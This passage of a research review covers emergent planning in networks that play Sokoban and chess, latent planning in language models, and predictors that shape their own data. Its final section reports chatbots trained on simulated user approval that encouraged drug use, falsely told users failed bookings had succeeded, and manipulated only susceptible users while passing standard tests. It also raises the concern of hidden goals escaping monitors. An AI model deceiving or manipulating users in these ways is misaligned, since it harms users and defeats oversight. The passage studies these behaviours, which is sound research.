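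This is the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and it is the weakest part of the case because it depends heavily on people interpreting examples. The evidence that plans influence behaviour is stronger. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each kind. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then edited its memory using the patterns that the probes had learned to recognise. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the whole level by the long route.

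Edits to the player's path succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route in 56 to 81 per cent. Random patterns of similar size succeeded about 30 per cent of the time for the player's path and 4 to 32 per cent for a box's route. Results with random patterns varied widely, so disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the network. The edits still succeeded much more often than random patterns for the player's path in every layer, and for box routes in the last layer.

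Edits could also improve the network's play. The researchers made 200 corridor levels like those described earlier. The network solved none of them if it had to move immediately, but it solved the vast majority if it had time to compute before moving. Adding an arrow that sent the first box out of the way let it solve levels without that extra time. This is hard to explain if the arrows are only a by-product of some other process that chooses the moves.

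Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better a probe could read the arrows, the more the network gained from extra thinking time. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because many things improve together early in training. But the network also gained most from extra time at the stages of training when extra time improved its arrows, which is a more specific correlation.

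### Harder levels, and walking in circles

The main editing experiments used levels with two clear options. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation FAR.AI trained their own DRC network and tested it on difficult standard levels. Their probe correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps ahead. But when they edited the planned direction of a push, the box went the new way only 49 per cent of the time. When they edited the planned direction of the player's own steps, the player went the new way 7 per cent of the time.

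Some of these failures would be expected of a planner. An arbitrary edit often calls for a push that would trap a box for good, and the network tended not to make such pushes. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate for boxes rose to 82 per cent. If they stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it. They also point out that they changed the memory at only one square, which left contradictory information at the others. The low figure for the player's steps may mean that the network mainly plans where the boxes go and works out the player's steps afterwards, as Bush and colleagues suspected from the mistakes in the arrows.

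Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network gains extra time to plan by walking in loops. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved about 60 per cent faster during these loops than at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the network to stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking, waiting replaced much of the looping. When the network failed a level that it could solve only with extra time, its mistake was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

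When it loops, the network gives up a little reward for computing time that helps it earn more later, and nobody designed it to do this. It could learn this without understanding what computing time is, because levels went better after a loop and training therefore strengthened the habit of looping in positions where the plan was still poor. The loops show that training can produce a behaviour that is useful only because it improves the system's own later decisions.

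### How the network builds a plan

It is less clear whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best, and they concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't do this. They found no signal for the value of each plan, and the network didn't need more thinking time on levels where a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions.

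Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out a large part of the mechanism from the weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a sheet with one number per square. In a channel for "box moves right", a high number on a square means a box there will move right. They classed 59 of the channels as "path channels", which hold the plan, and found no clear role for 21 others.

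First, some weights respond to the board by putting high numbers next to boxes and targets. Other weights form paths by copying these numbers from square to square in a straight line, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker connections let a path turn when it can't continue straight. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the copying weights spread back from the dead end, erasing the path and leaving room for another. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

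The copying weights encode where a box will be after a push in a given direction, so they contain part of a model of the game. The designers had left such a model out, but training produced part of one. Richens and colleagues proved a general theorem that one can recover a world model from a capable agent's choices. In this network, researchers can also identify the weights that hold part of the model and the process that uses them to plan.

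Several tests support this account. When the researchers wiped the values stored in the path channels, forcing the network to recompute them from the current board, its solve rate fell by 58 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 11 per cent, and wiping a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41 per cent. Multiplying the copying weights by 1.4 made long paths more stable and let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. The researchers found the same main structures in four other networks they had trained from different random starting points.

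The mechanism also provides some evidence that the network chooses between options. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the channels at first, and then one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that learned optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about FAR.AI's earlier work, had already described the network as a mesa-optimizer.

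Whether that label fits depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. The best candidate for an objective is the set of numbers in the path channels, which work somewhat like estimates of how good each move is. They don't quite match the reward, because the network lost points for every step, but the numbers don't measure a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path's two ends meet sooner. Nobody has found a component that scores whole plans and compares them, so under the strict definition the network is at best a borderline case. It fits Carlsmith's looser notion of a planner better, since it uses a partial model of the game to work out a course of action and then carries it out.

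### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, and researchers trained it in order to study it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, which people built to win at chess and which is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Normally a hand-written search program consults the network about many possible positions before choosing a move. Jenner and colleagues removed the search program and studied the network alone, which takes in one position and gives a probability for every legal move. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, and without the search program it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

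In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Without the rook move, the knight move just loses a piece, so a network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the move to g6. Leela's network, like the DRC network, keeps separate numbers for each square, so the researchers could test this directly.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and dropped those that a weaker network could solve or that Leela's network got wrong, which left 22,500. For each puzzle, they also made a slightly altered board, choosing a change that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela's network on the original puzzle, but replaced the numbers at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the correct move much less likely, the network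 must have been using the information at that square.

The destination of the third move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. A substitution there at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The square where the boards differed and the destination of the first move also mattered, for obvious reasons. Among the other 61 squares, a substitution at the most sensitive one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to only about 37 per cent.

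Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one connection had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. Cutting the component's 4,095 other connections together did much less damage. A probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

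The puzzles were a favourable sample. All were hard for a weaker network, and in 83 per cent of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were smaller in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, or that it compares several lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines, up to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn. The probes became less accurate with distance, and by the seventh move their accuracy was low, though still better than on an untrained network. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it compares the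 two lines. But the mechanism varied widely with the pattern of captures and with whether checkmate was near. Probes found some information about the squares of the opponent's moves, but those squares had little direct effect when they differed from the player's own. This is odd for a system that reasons through the game turn by turn, and Cruz says the results can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

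### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Even if the network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which stopping at some earlier layer would have produced the correct move, but the full network chose a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles led to a forced checkmate.

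The look-ahead seemed to work much as usual in these puzzles. The third-move square still had an outsized effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved. But the last layers shifted towards cautious play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to "safety priors", their term for a learned preference for safe chess moves. When they adjusted the network's activity to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the puzzles.

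That adjustment probably did more than uncover solutions that the network had already found. In a broader set of puzzles, it also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had got right, so it may simply have made the network favor riskier moves. The evidence that the look-ahead was intact is stronger than the evidence about what overrode it.

The training objective was not at fault, because Leela's network learns to match the results of the search program, and in these puzzles the search put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move. The network had apparently learned a tendency that helped it in ordinary games but made it play worse in these puzzles. Carlsmith's distinction between being able to plan and having one's behaviour driven by planning therefore applies even to a chess network, and someone who judged the network only by its moves would underestimate what it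 can compute.

### How much of the planning was undesigned

Nobody programmed planning into these networks, but Guez and colleagues, who built the Sokoban network, hoped it would learn to plan. They wanted a design that could represent many planning procedures, and they wrote that they would "trust in standard model-free reinforcement learning algorithms to discover the capacity to plan." They chose puzzles that are very hard to solve without foresight. The result is good evidence that training can find a planning procedure when planning helps with the task, but weaker evidence that developers who want something else will get a planner by accident.

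The design also helped planning develop. A network whose memory was not laid out like the board solved only 74 per cent of the easiest levels, and a simple network of that type did not improve with extra thinking time. But the repeated passes may not be essential. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a network without them, and in a DRC network that played a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

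The Sokoban results fit the theoretical argument that varied tasks favour search over stored answers, but they don't test it directly. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels, and measured only how well they played. A direct test would require looking inside such networks to see how many levels it takes before a plan appears. The results do weaken one reason to think learned planning is far off. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, yet the Sokoban planner dates from that year and is very small.

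Leela is a weaker example of planning that arose by accident, because its network learned from the output of a search program that plans ahead. Some of the network's look-ahead may be a compressed copy of that program's search. In this respect Leela is closer to a language model, which learns from text written by people who plan.

In both games, the developers chose the goal. Because of a small mismatch between the Sokoban reward and the network's internal numbers, the network did not favor shorter paths in some cases, but its goal was still to get boxes onto targets. With a modified output stage, it could pursue the same goal on larger boards and solve some levels larger than any it had trained on. Its only inputs are pictures of the board and its only actions are steps in four directions, so it has no way to represent people, resources outside the puzzle, or the possibility of being switched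 off. Leela's network looks ahead, but it could still serve as a tool in Karnofsky's sense by showing a player the moves it rates most highly.

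## Planning inside language models trained to predict text

The Sokoban network's designers hoped it would learn to plan, and the game rewarded it for the results of long sequences of moves. Neither is true of pretraining a language model. The model is given an existing document, which its predictions can't change, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training raises the probability of the token that came next. If planning appears even here, training can produce it in a system that its developers meant only to predict text.

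Prediction can still require looking ahead. Suppose a document says "The bird that can turn its head almost right round is". An article probably comes next, and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that comes later. If the model has already predicted "owl", it can give "an" a high probability. Otherwise, it does best to favour "a", which is more common. Poets also prepare for a rhyme several words in advance, so a model that predicts the rhyme early can better predict the middle of the line.

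To generate text with a pretrained model, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's predictions therefore affect the text, unlike in training. A model that predicts a line will end in "rabbit" gives higher probability to words that lead up to "rabbit", so the line probably will end that way. The prediction, which in training was a forecast of what some author would write, now functions as a plan, although training never rewarded the model for making anything happen.

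### What the training signal can reward

When a language model processes a token, it can use the results of its internal computations on earlier tokens. Training therefore adjusts the computation at each token partly according to how well the model predicts later ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) called computation that is useless for the next token but helps with later ones "pre-caching". Under their alternative hypothesis, "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of that computation happens to be useful again later.

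To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier computation. A myopic model can still read its earlier activity, but training hasn't shaped that activity for later use. The performance gap between it and an ordinary model measures how much the preparation helps.

Preparing for later outputs greatly reduced error on an artificial task. The model saw a stream of random numbers and sometimes had to output the sum of a complicated function of each of the last ten. This sum is hard to compute all at once but easy if the model has processed each number as it arrived. When the sums came up 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003. The myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 a model would get by always answering zero.

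The result was different for models trained on real text. In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't look at earlier tokens scored 5.33, so nearly all the benefit of context remained when training didn't reward preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models mostly compute what helps predict the next token, and that the same information turns out to be useful later. But in a series of models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size, and it was no longer negligible in the largest.

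Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training could make models safer or easier to understand, but it would not prevent all planning. A model could still work out "owl" in order to write "an", because this foresight improves its prediction of the very next token.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, described another way information about the future can get into a model. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position will also appear at others where it isn't. They studied a network that learned to represent the Othello board while learning to predict legal moves. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The training signal from the next move had no clear effect on how the network learned to represent those squares, but pre-caching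 and shared weights both did. A researcher may therefore find a forecast inside a model that is there only because the weights are shared.

### A puzzle that next-token training failed to teach

Even where planning would lower the prediction error, training may not produce it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a small puzzle to show this. Several chains of points lead away from a common start, and one ends at a goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the links, and must write out the chain that connects the start to the goal. Working backwards from the goal is easy, because only one link leads into each point. But the model must write the chain from the start, where all the chains look alike.

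During training, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it is predicting. For every step after the first, it can therefore take a shortcut by finding the previous point in the list of links and copying the point it leads to, without using any information about the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, only the first step still produces errors to learn from, and getting that step right requires the whole backward trace. If, for illustration, the trace had five stages with ten possible operations at each, there would be 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct stages would usually score no better than one with none.

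The models in the experiment fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same kind they did no better than choosing a chain at random. Networks of two different designs failed, and so did a larger, pretrained GPT-2. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that chain to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Yet models that learned to write the answer in reverse did far better, so the networks could represent a solution. This is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described, in which planning would score best but no series of small improvements leads to it.

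Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle is an extreme case because it gives almost no partial credit for looking ahead, whereas ordinary text contains many easy cases like "an owl". Later work also suggests that how far a model looks ahead depends on its data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's internal activity reveals about later tokens before the model produces the next one. With text from an artificial grammar, the activity revealed mainly the next few tokens. On long path-finding problems, it also revealed a good deal about later steps, even in models trained only on the next token. The measure can't establish that the models used this information, but the result is evidence against treating the puzzle as typical of all path-finding.

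### The rhyming couplet

Much more direct evidence came in 2025 from an experiment at Anthropic on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for a word that both rhymed and made sense.

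The researchers examined the model's "features", patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the ending changed too, since the comparison introduced by "like" had suited only the rabbit. The researchers could also insert a word that fitted neither the rhyme nor the subject. Inserting "green" turned a line about a peaceful night into one about a green meadow. In tests on 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

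Maar, Paperno and colleagues object in *What's the Plan?* (2026) that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Anthropic's team found planned words in only about half the poems it investigated. Either the model often improvises or the method misses some of the features. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained as an assistant after it learned to predict text, so the experiment can't settle whether prediction alone would have produced the planning.

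### Planning forwards and backwards in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in models that anyone can download. Under their stricter definition, a model engages in latent planning only if it internally represents a future word or concept and that representation meets two conditions.

- *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to produce that word later on, and not merely as the next token.
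- *Backward planning.* The representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare the way for it.

Many apparent plans fail the backward condition. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whichever city is the capital, so the representation probably doesn't affect the words leading up to "Austin". Similarly, if a model can only count 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its outputs far in advance even though the model does no planning.

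Their main test used descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". They ran it on five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 called for "an". Every model was right in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed "a", but a model that hadn't selected the noun in advance would also write "a". In the cases that needed "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were right some of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

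The small models failed even when they could work out what came later. A related test began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the answer didn't influence the verb they chose before it.

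In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they fed into features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such planning features in cases the models had got right, "an" became less likely where it was correct. Multiplying the features by five in cases the models had got wrong made the correct "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which apparently have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither switching off nor boosting the planning features had much effect where the right answer was "a", as expected if the plan matters only when the model has to depart from its default.

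The "accountant" feature might instead raise the probability of "an" directly, only because the network encodes the two in similar ways. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. Most of the benefit disappeared, so the intermediate features that promote "an" must contribute to it. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word and be spelling it out rather than planning. Hanna and Ameisen find this implausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models showed the same pattern.

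The ability varies between tasks. Spanish nouns determine whether the article is "el" or "la", but the models had few planning features on a Spanish version of the test, and none of them got "la" right more than 60 per cent of the time. Results were better on a small test of Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped the planning features of two sentences, the measure word changed as predicted in about half the cases in the largest model. Hanna and Ameisen infer that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning is simple and often useful, rather than acquiring one general skill.

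### How far ahead the plans reach

An article comes just before its noun, so these tests involve very short plans. To test longer ones, Hanna and Ameisen returned to couplets and found little sign of the planning that Anthropic's team had reported in Claude. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. It began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, certain features caused it to retrieve the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

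In the larger models, replacing that stored sound with another changed the rhyme as intended in about 40 per cent of cases, so the forward condition was met. To test the backward condition, the researchers took lines written with and without the replacement, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while steering it towards the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both kinds of line, so the words it had written under steering led into that rhyme no better than the original words did.

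Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a different rhyme, they computed the average difference in internal activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Without steering, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues then showed models only the second line, without its last word, and asked them to complete it. Every model supplied a word from the intended rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

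These findings conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues' test requires only that the line make the rhyme more likely than chance, and one word just before the end could do that, as "golden" does for "light". In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, two components accounted for most of the steering effect in the couplets they analysed, and those components mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found some features in their largest model that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". When they activated such features while the model was writing ordinary prose, only about a tenth of the outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase around it. Both studies are consistent with plans that cover a few words, but neither shows that open models of this size routinely arrange a whole line around its ending.

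### Information that the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where models store information about a coming rhyme, and whether they use it there. They trained probes to predict the last word of a couplet from the model's activity at the line break. In the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first token after it. In ordinary text, by contrast, a probe for the token eight places ahead was about as accurate as guessing from word frequencies. Taken alone, the probe results would suggest that large models generally settle on a rhyme before they begin the line.

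The interventions gave different results. Ma and Rui replaced a model's activity at one token with its activity from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as a first line ending in "fear" instead of "fright". They then counted how often the second line switched to the substituted rhyme.

| Model | Replacement at the last word of the first line | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
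| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui tested 14 models, and only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model made substantial use of the information at the line break. They traced most of the effect in that model to five components that copy the rhyme information from the preceding word. The other models kept using the last word of the first line. Looking back at "fright" whenever a rhyme is due is more like remembering a constraint than choosing "night" in advance. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but the differences between the models are too large to result from the small sample alone. Size alone doesn't explain the differences either, because the Llama model is more than twice as big as the Gemma model.

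Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap when they asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the prompt's last token. But when they replaced all the activity at that token with activity from another story, the other story's animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time. The models may not have needed to choose an animal early, since a phrase like "a small, curious" can introduce almost any animal.

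### What pretraining does by itself

Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used models that had received further training to follow instructions. "Base" models, which have only been through pretraining, matter more for the question of emergent agency, and an appendix compares the two kinds. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models wrote "an" correctly slightly more often than the instruction-trained models. On the test with the dogs, only the instruction-trained models learned to write "is" reliably, although the base models could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article test resembles ordinary pretraining text, whereas arithmetic is a focus of later training.

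That comparison covers only what the models wrote, so it doesn't establish that the base models used planning features. Maar and colleagues intervened on base models as well. In all 23 models they tested on question answering, steering the model from a noun like "eye" towards one like "heart" changed its choice between "an" and "a" before the noun appeared. Planning was usually stronger in instruction-trained models, but base models showed it too. This is good evidence that learning to predict text is enough to produce some latent planning, and that planning is more clearly undesigned than the Sokoban network's.

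This is a modest case of planning within one task, the lowest of the four levels. The plans end with the phrase or the line, and the goals come from the prompt or from grammar. No model in these experiments pursued an outcome from one text to the next, or took account of resources or shutdown. The models aim at a word in their own output. A model can plan to end a line with "rabbit" without representing how the couplet will affect a reader, so this falls short of agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense. The model may only be reproducing the way people write when they have a rhyme in mind.

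A similar mechanism could matter more if the planned output were a conclusion instead of a rhyme. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The answer must have influenced the reasoning before appearing in the text, and a reader who trusted the reasoning would be misled. Hanna and Ameisen worry that strong latent planning would let a model work towards a hidden goal without alerting people who monitor what it writes. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but models of that size struggle with the complex tasks where it might appear, so their result is weak evidence about much larger systems.

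Pretraining may also put little pressure on a model to plan. Suppose a document contains the phrase "an accountant". If the model fails to foresee "accountant" and gives "an" a low probability, the document still supplies "an", which makes the noun easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on Bachmann and Nagarajan, suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text could favour planning more strongly, because the model has to continue from its own bad choices.

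## Training experiments that change what a model is rewarded for

A model's predictions don't change a pretraining document, but they can change the readers of a news site that uses them to recommend articles. Suppose developers train a system to predict which articles each reader will click on, and score it by its accuracy. The score rises if the system learns more about its readers, which is what the developers want, but also if the readers become easier to predict, perhaps because the recommendations have narrowed their interests or driven away people with unusual tastes.

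Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when training would lead a system to raise its score by changing its users. They call it "auto-induced distributional shift" when a system's outputs change the data it later receives. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. Later researchers study the same effect under the name "performative prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of borrowers who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a credit model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can also change which tasks its users attempt. The concern is that training may favour certain outputs because of the changes they cause.

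### Predictors that made their own task easier

An ordinary training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current example. If today's recommendation makes tomorrow's readers easier to predict, the step does not reward that effect. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to change the readers as present but "hidden" from the learner.

Krueger and colleagues suspected that an outer training loop would reveal an incentive for learners to make their own environment easier. Developers use outer loops to tune the training process itself, for example by running several copies of a system and keeping the best. The experiment used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly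 varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose earlier outputs happened to make its environment easier will have a lower error at the next comparison, so its weights spread.

In the simplest test, the predictor consists of two numbers, its guesses for two random quantities that each average zero. Zero is the best guess for both if the predictor doesn't try to influence the outcome. But if its guess for the second quantity is above 0.5, the first quantity will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it perfectly predictable. The score is the squared error, so guessing just above 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the average error per step. Doing so therefore lowers the total error whenever the first quantity normally has a variance above 0.25. Predictors almost never learned to do this under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training with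 a large population.

In another test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised the current step's reward by half a point but lowered the next step's by a whole point. Always defecting would therefore average minus half a point per step, compared with zero for always cooperating. The researchers rewarded each learner only for the current step, so it should have defected, and under ordinary training it did. Adding the outer loop often led to cooperation, especially with large populations and frequent comparisons.

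One reason is that the outer loop judges a learner after several steps, when its earlier cooperation has already raised its reward. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Their explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit and looks better than it should. This kind of correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's value from past rewards, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting point.

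Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the system showed a reader an article at the top of the page, that type of reader became more interested in similar articles. Readers also used the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. A small network learned to predict their clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Better predictions don't fully explain the extra change, because among learners with the same accuracy, population-based training still caused more change once accuracy passed 60 per cent, though it caused less below that. The experiment shows that a change of training method can increase a system's effects on its users while the official objective stays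 the same. It can't show how much real recommenders change people, because the researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation.

None of this required the learner to plan. A predictor made of two numbers can't represent possible futures or choose between them. The outer loop selected a predictor whose guesses made its own task easier. Researchers looking for learned planning inside such a system would find none, even though its behaviour served an outcome nobody had chosen.

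Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy. They rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, though learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when populations were small and comparisons were very frequent. In the news simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce the changes in readers, possibly because the copies had become different from one another and needed different predictions.

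Even without an outer loop, a model could come to favour predictions that make themselves true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that this could happen if the model learns to search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might also start to do this once it is in use and knows that it can influence events. Checking whether its predictions come true wouldn't necessarily expose the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass demanding tests of accuracy on average. Some of these predictions match the resulting probabilities exactly but explain none of the differences between cases. For example, a forecast might give every pupil an even chance of passing, and teachers might respond in a way that makes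 the chances even.

### Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing its users

When the reward comes from users, the incentive to influence them is obvious. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from users simulated by other language models, which rated the replies. They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. Each round of training made replies with especially good ratings more likely and those with especially bad ratings less likely. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble.

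- *Therapy.* Users wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs or steal, and liked replies that supported them.
- *Booking.* Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. If they tried it they enjoyed it, and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
- *Politics.* Users liked replies that agreed with their opinions.

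Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip. The advice chatbot left out the risks of what users were considering, which made them more likely to go ahead. The advice chatbot came closest to steering events in the world, because its reward depended on what the user did between messages. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

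The researchers next varied the therapy users so that most disliked harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent would reward it, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

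Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even up to 75 per cent of the training data, had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behaviour, although it improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot became more likely to discourage people from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

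These chatbots probably did not plan. Most conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so a learned habit of validating a certain kind of user would be enough to explain their behavior. When the researchers had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by claiming it was for the user's own good. It fairly often wrote of manipulating or deceiving users for their supposed benefit, but only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training.

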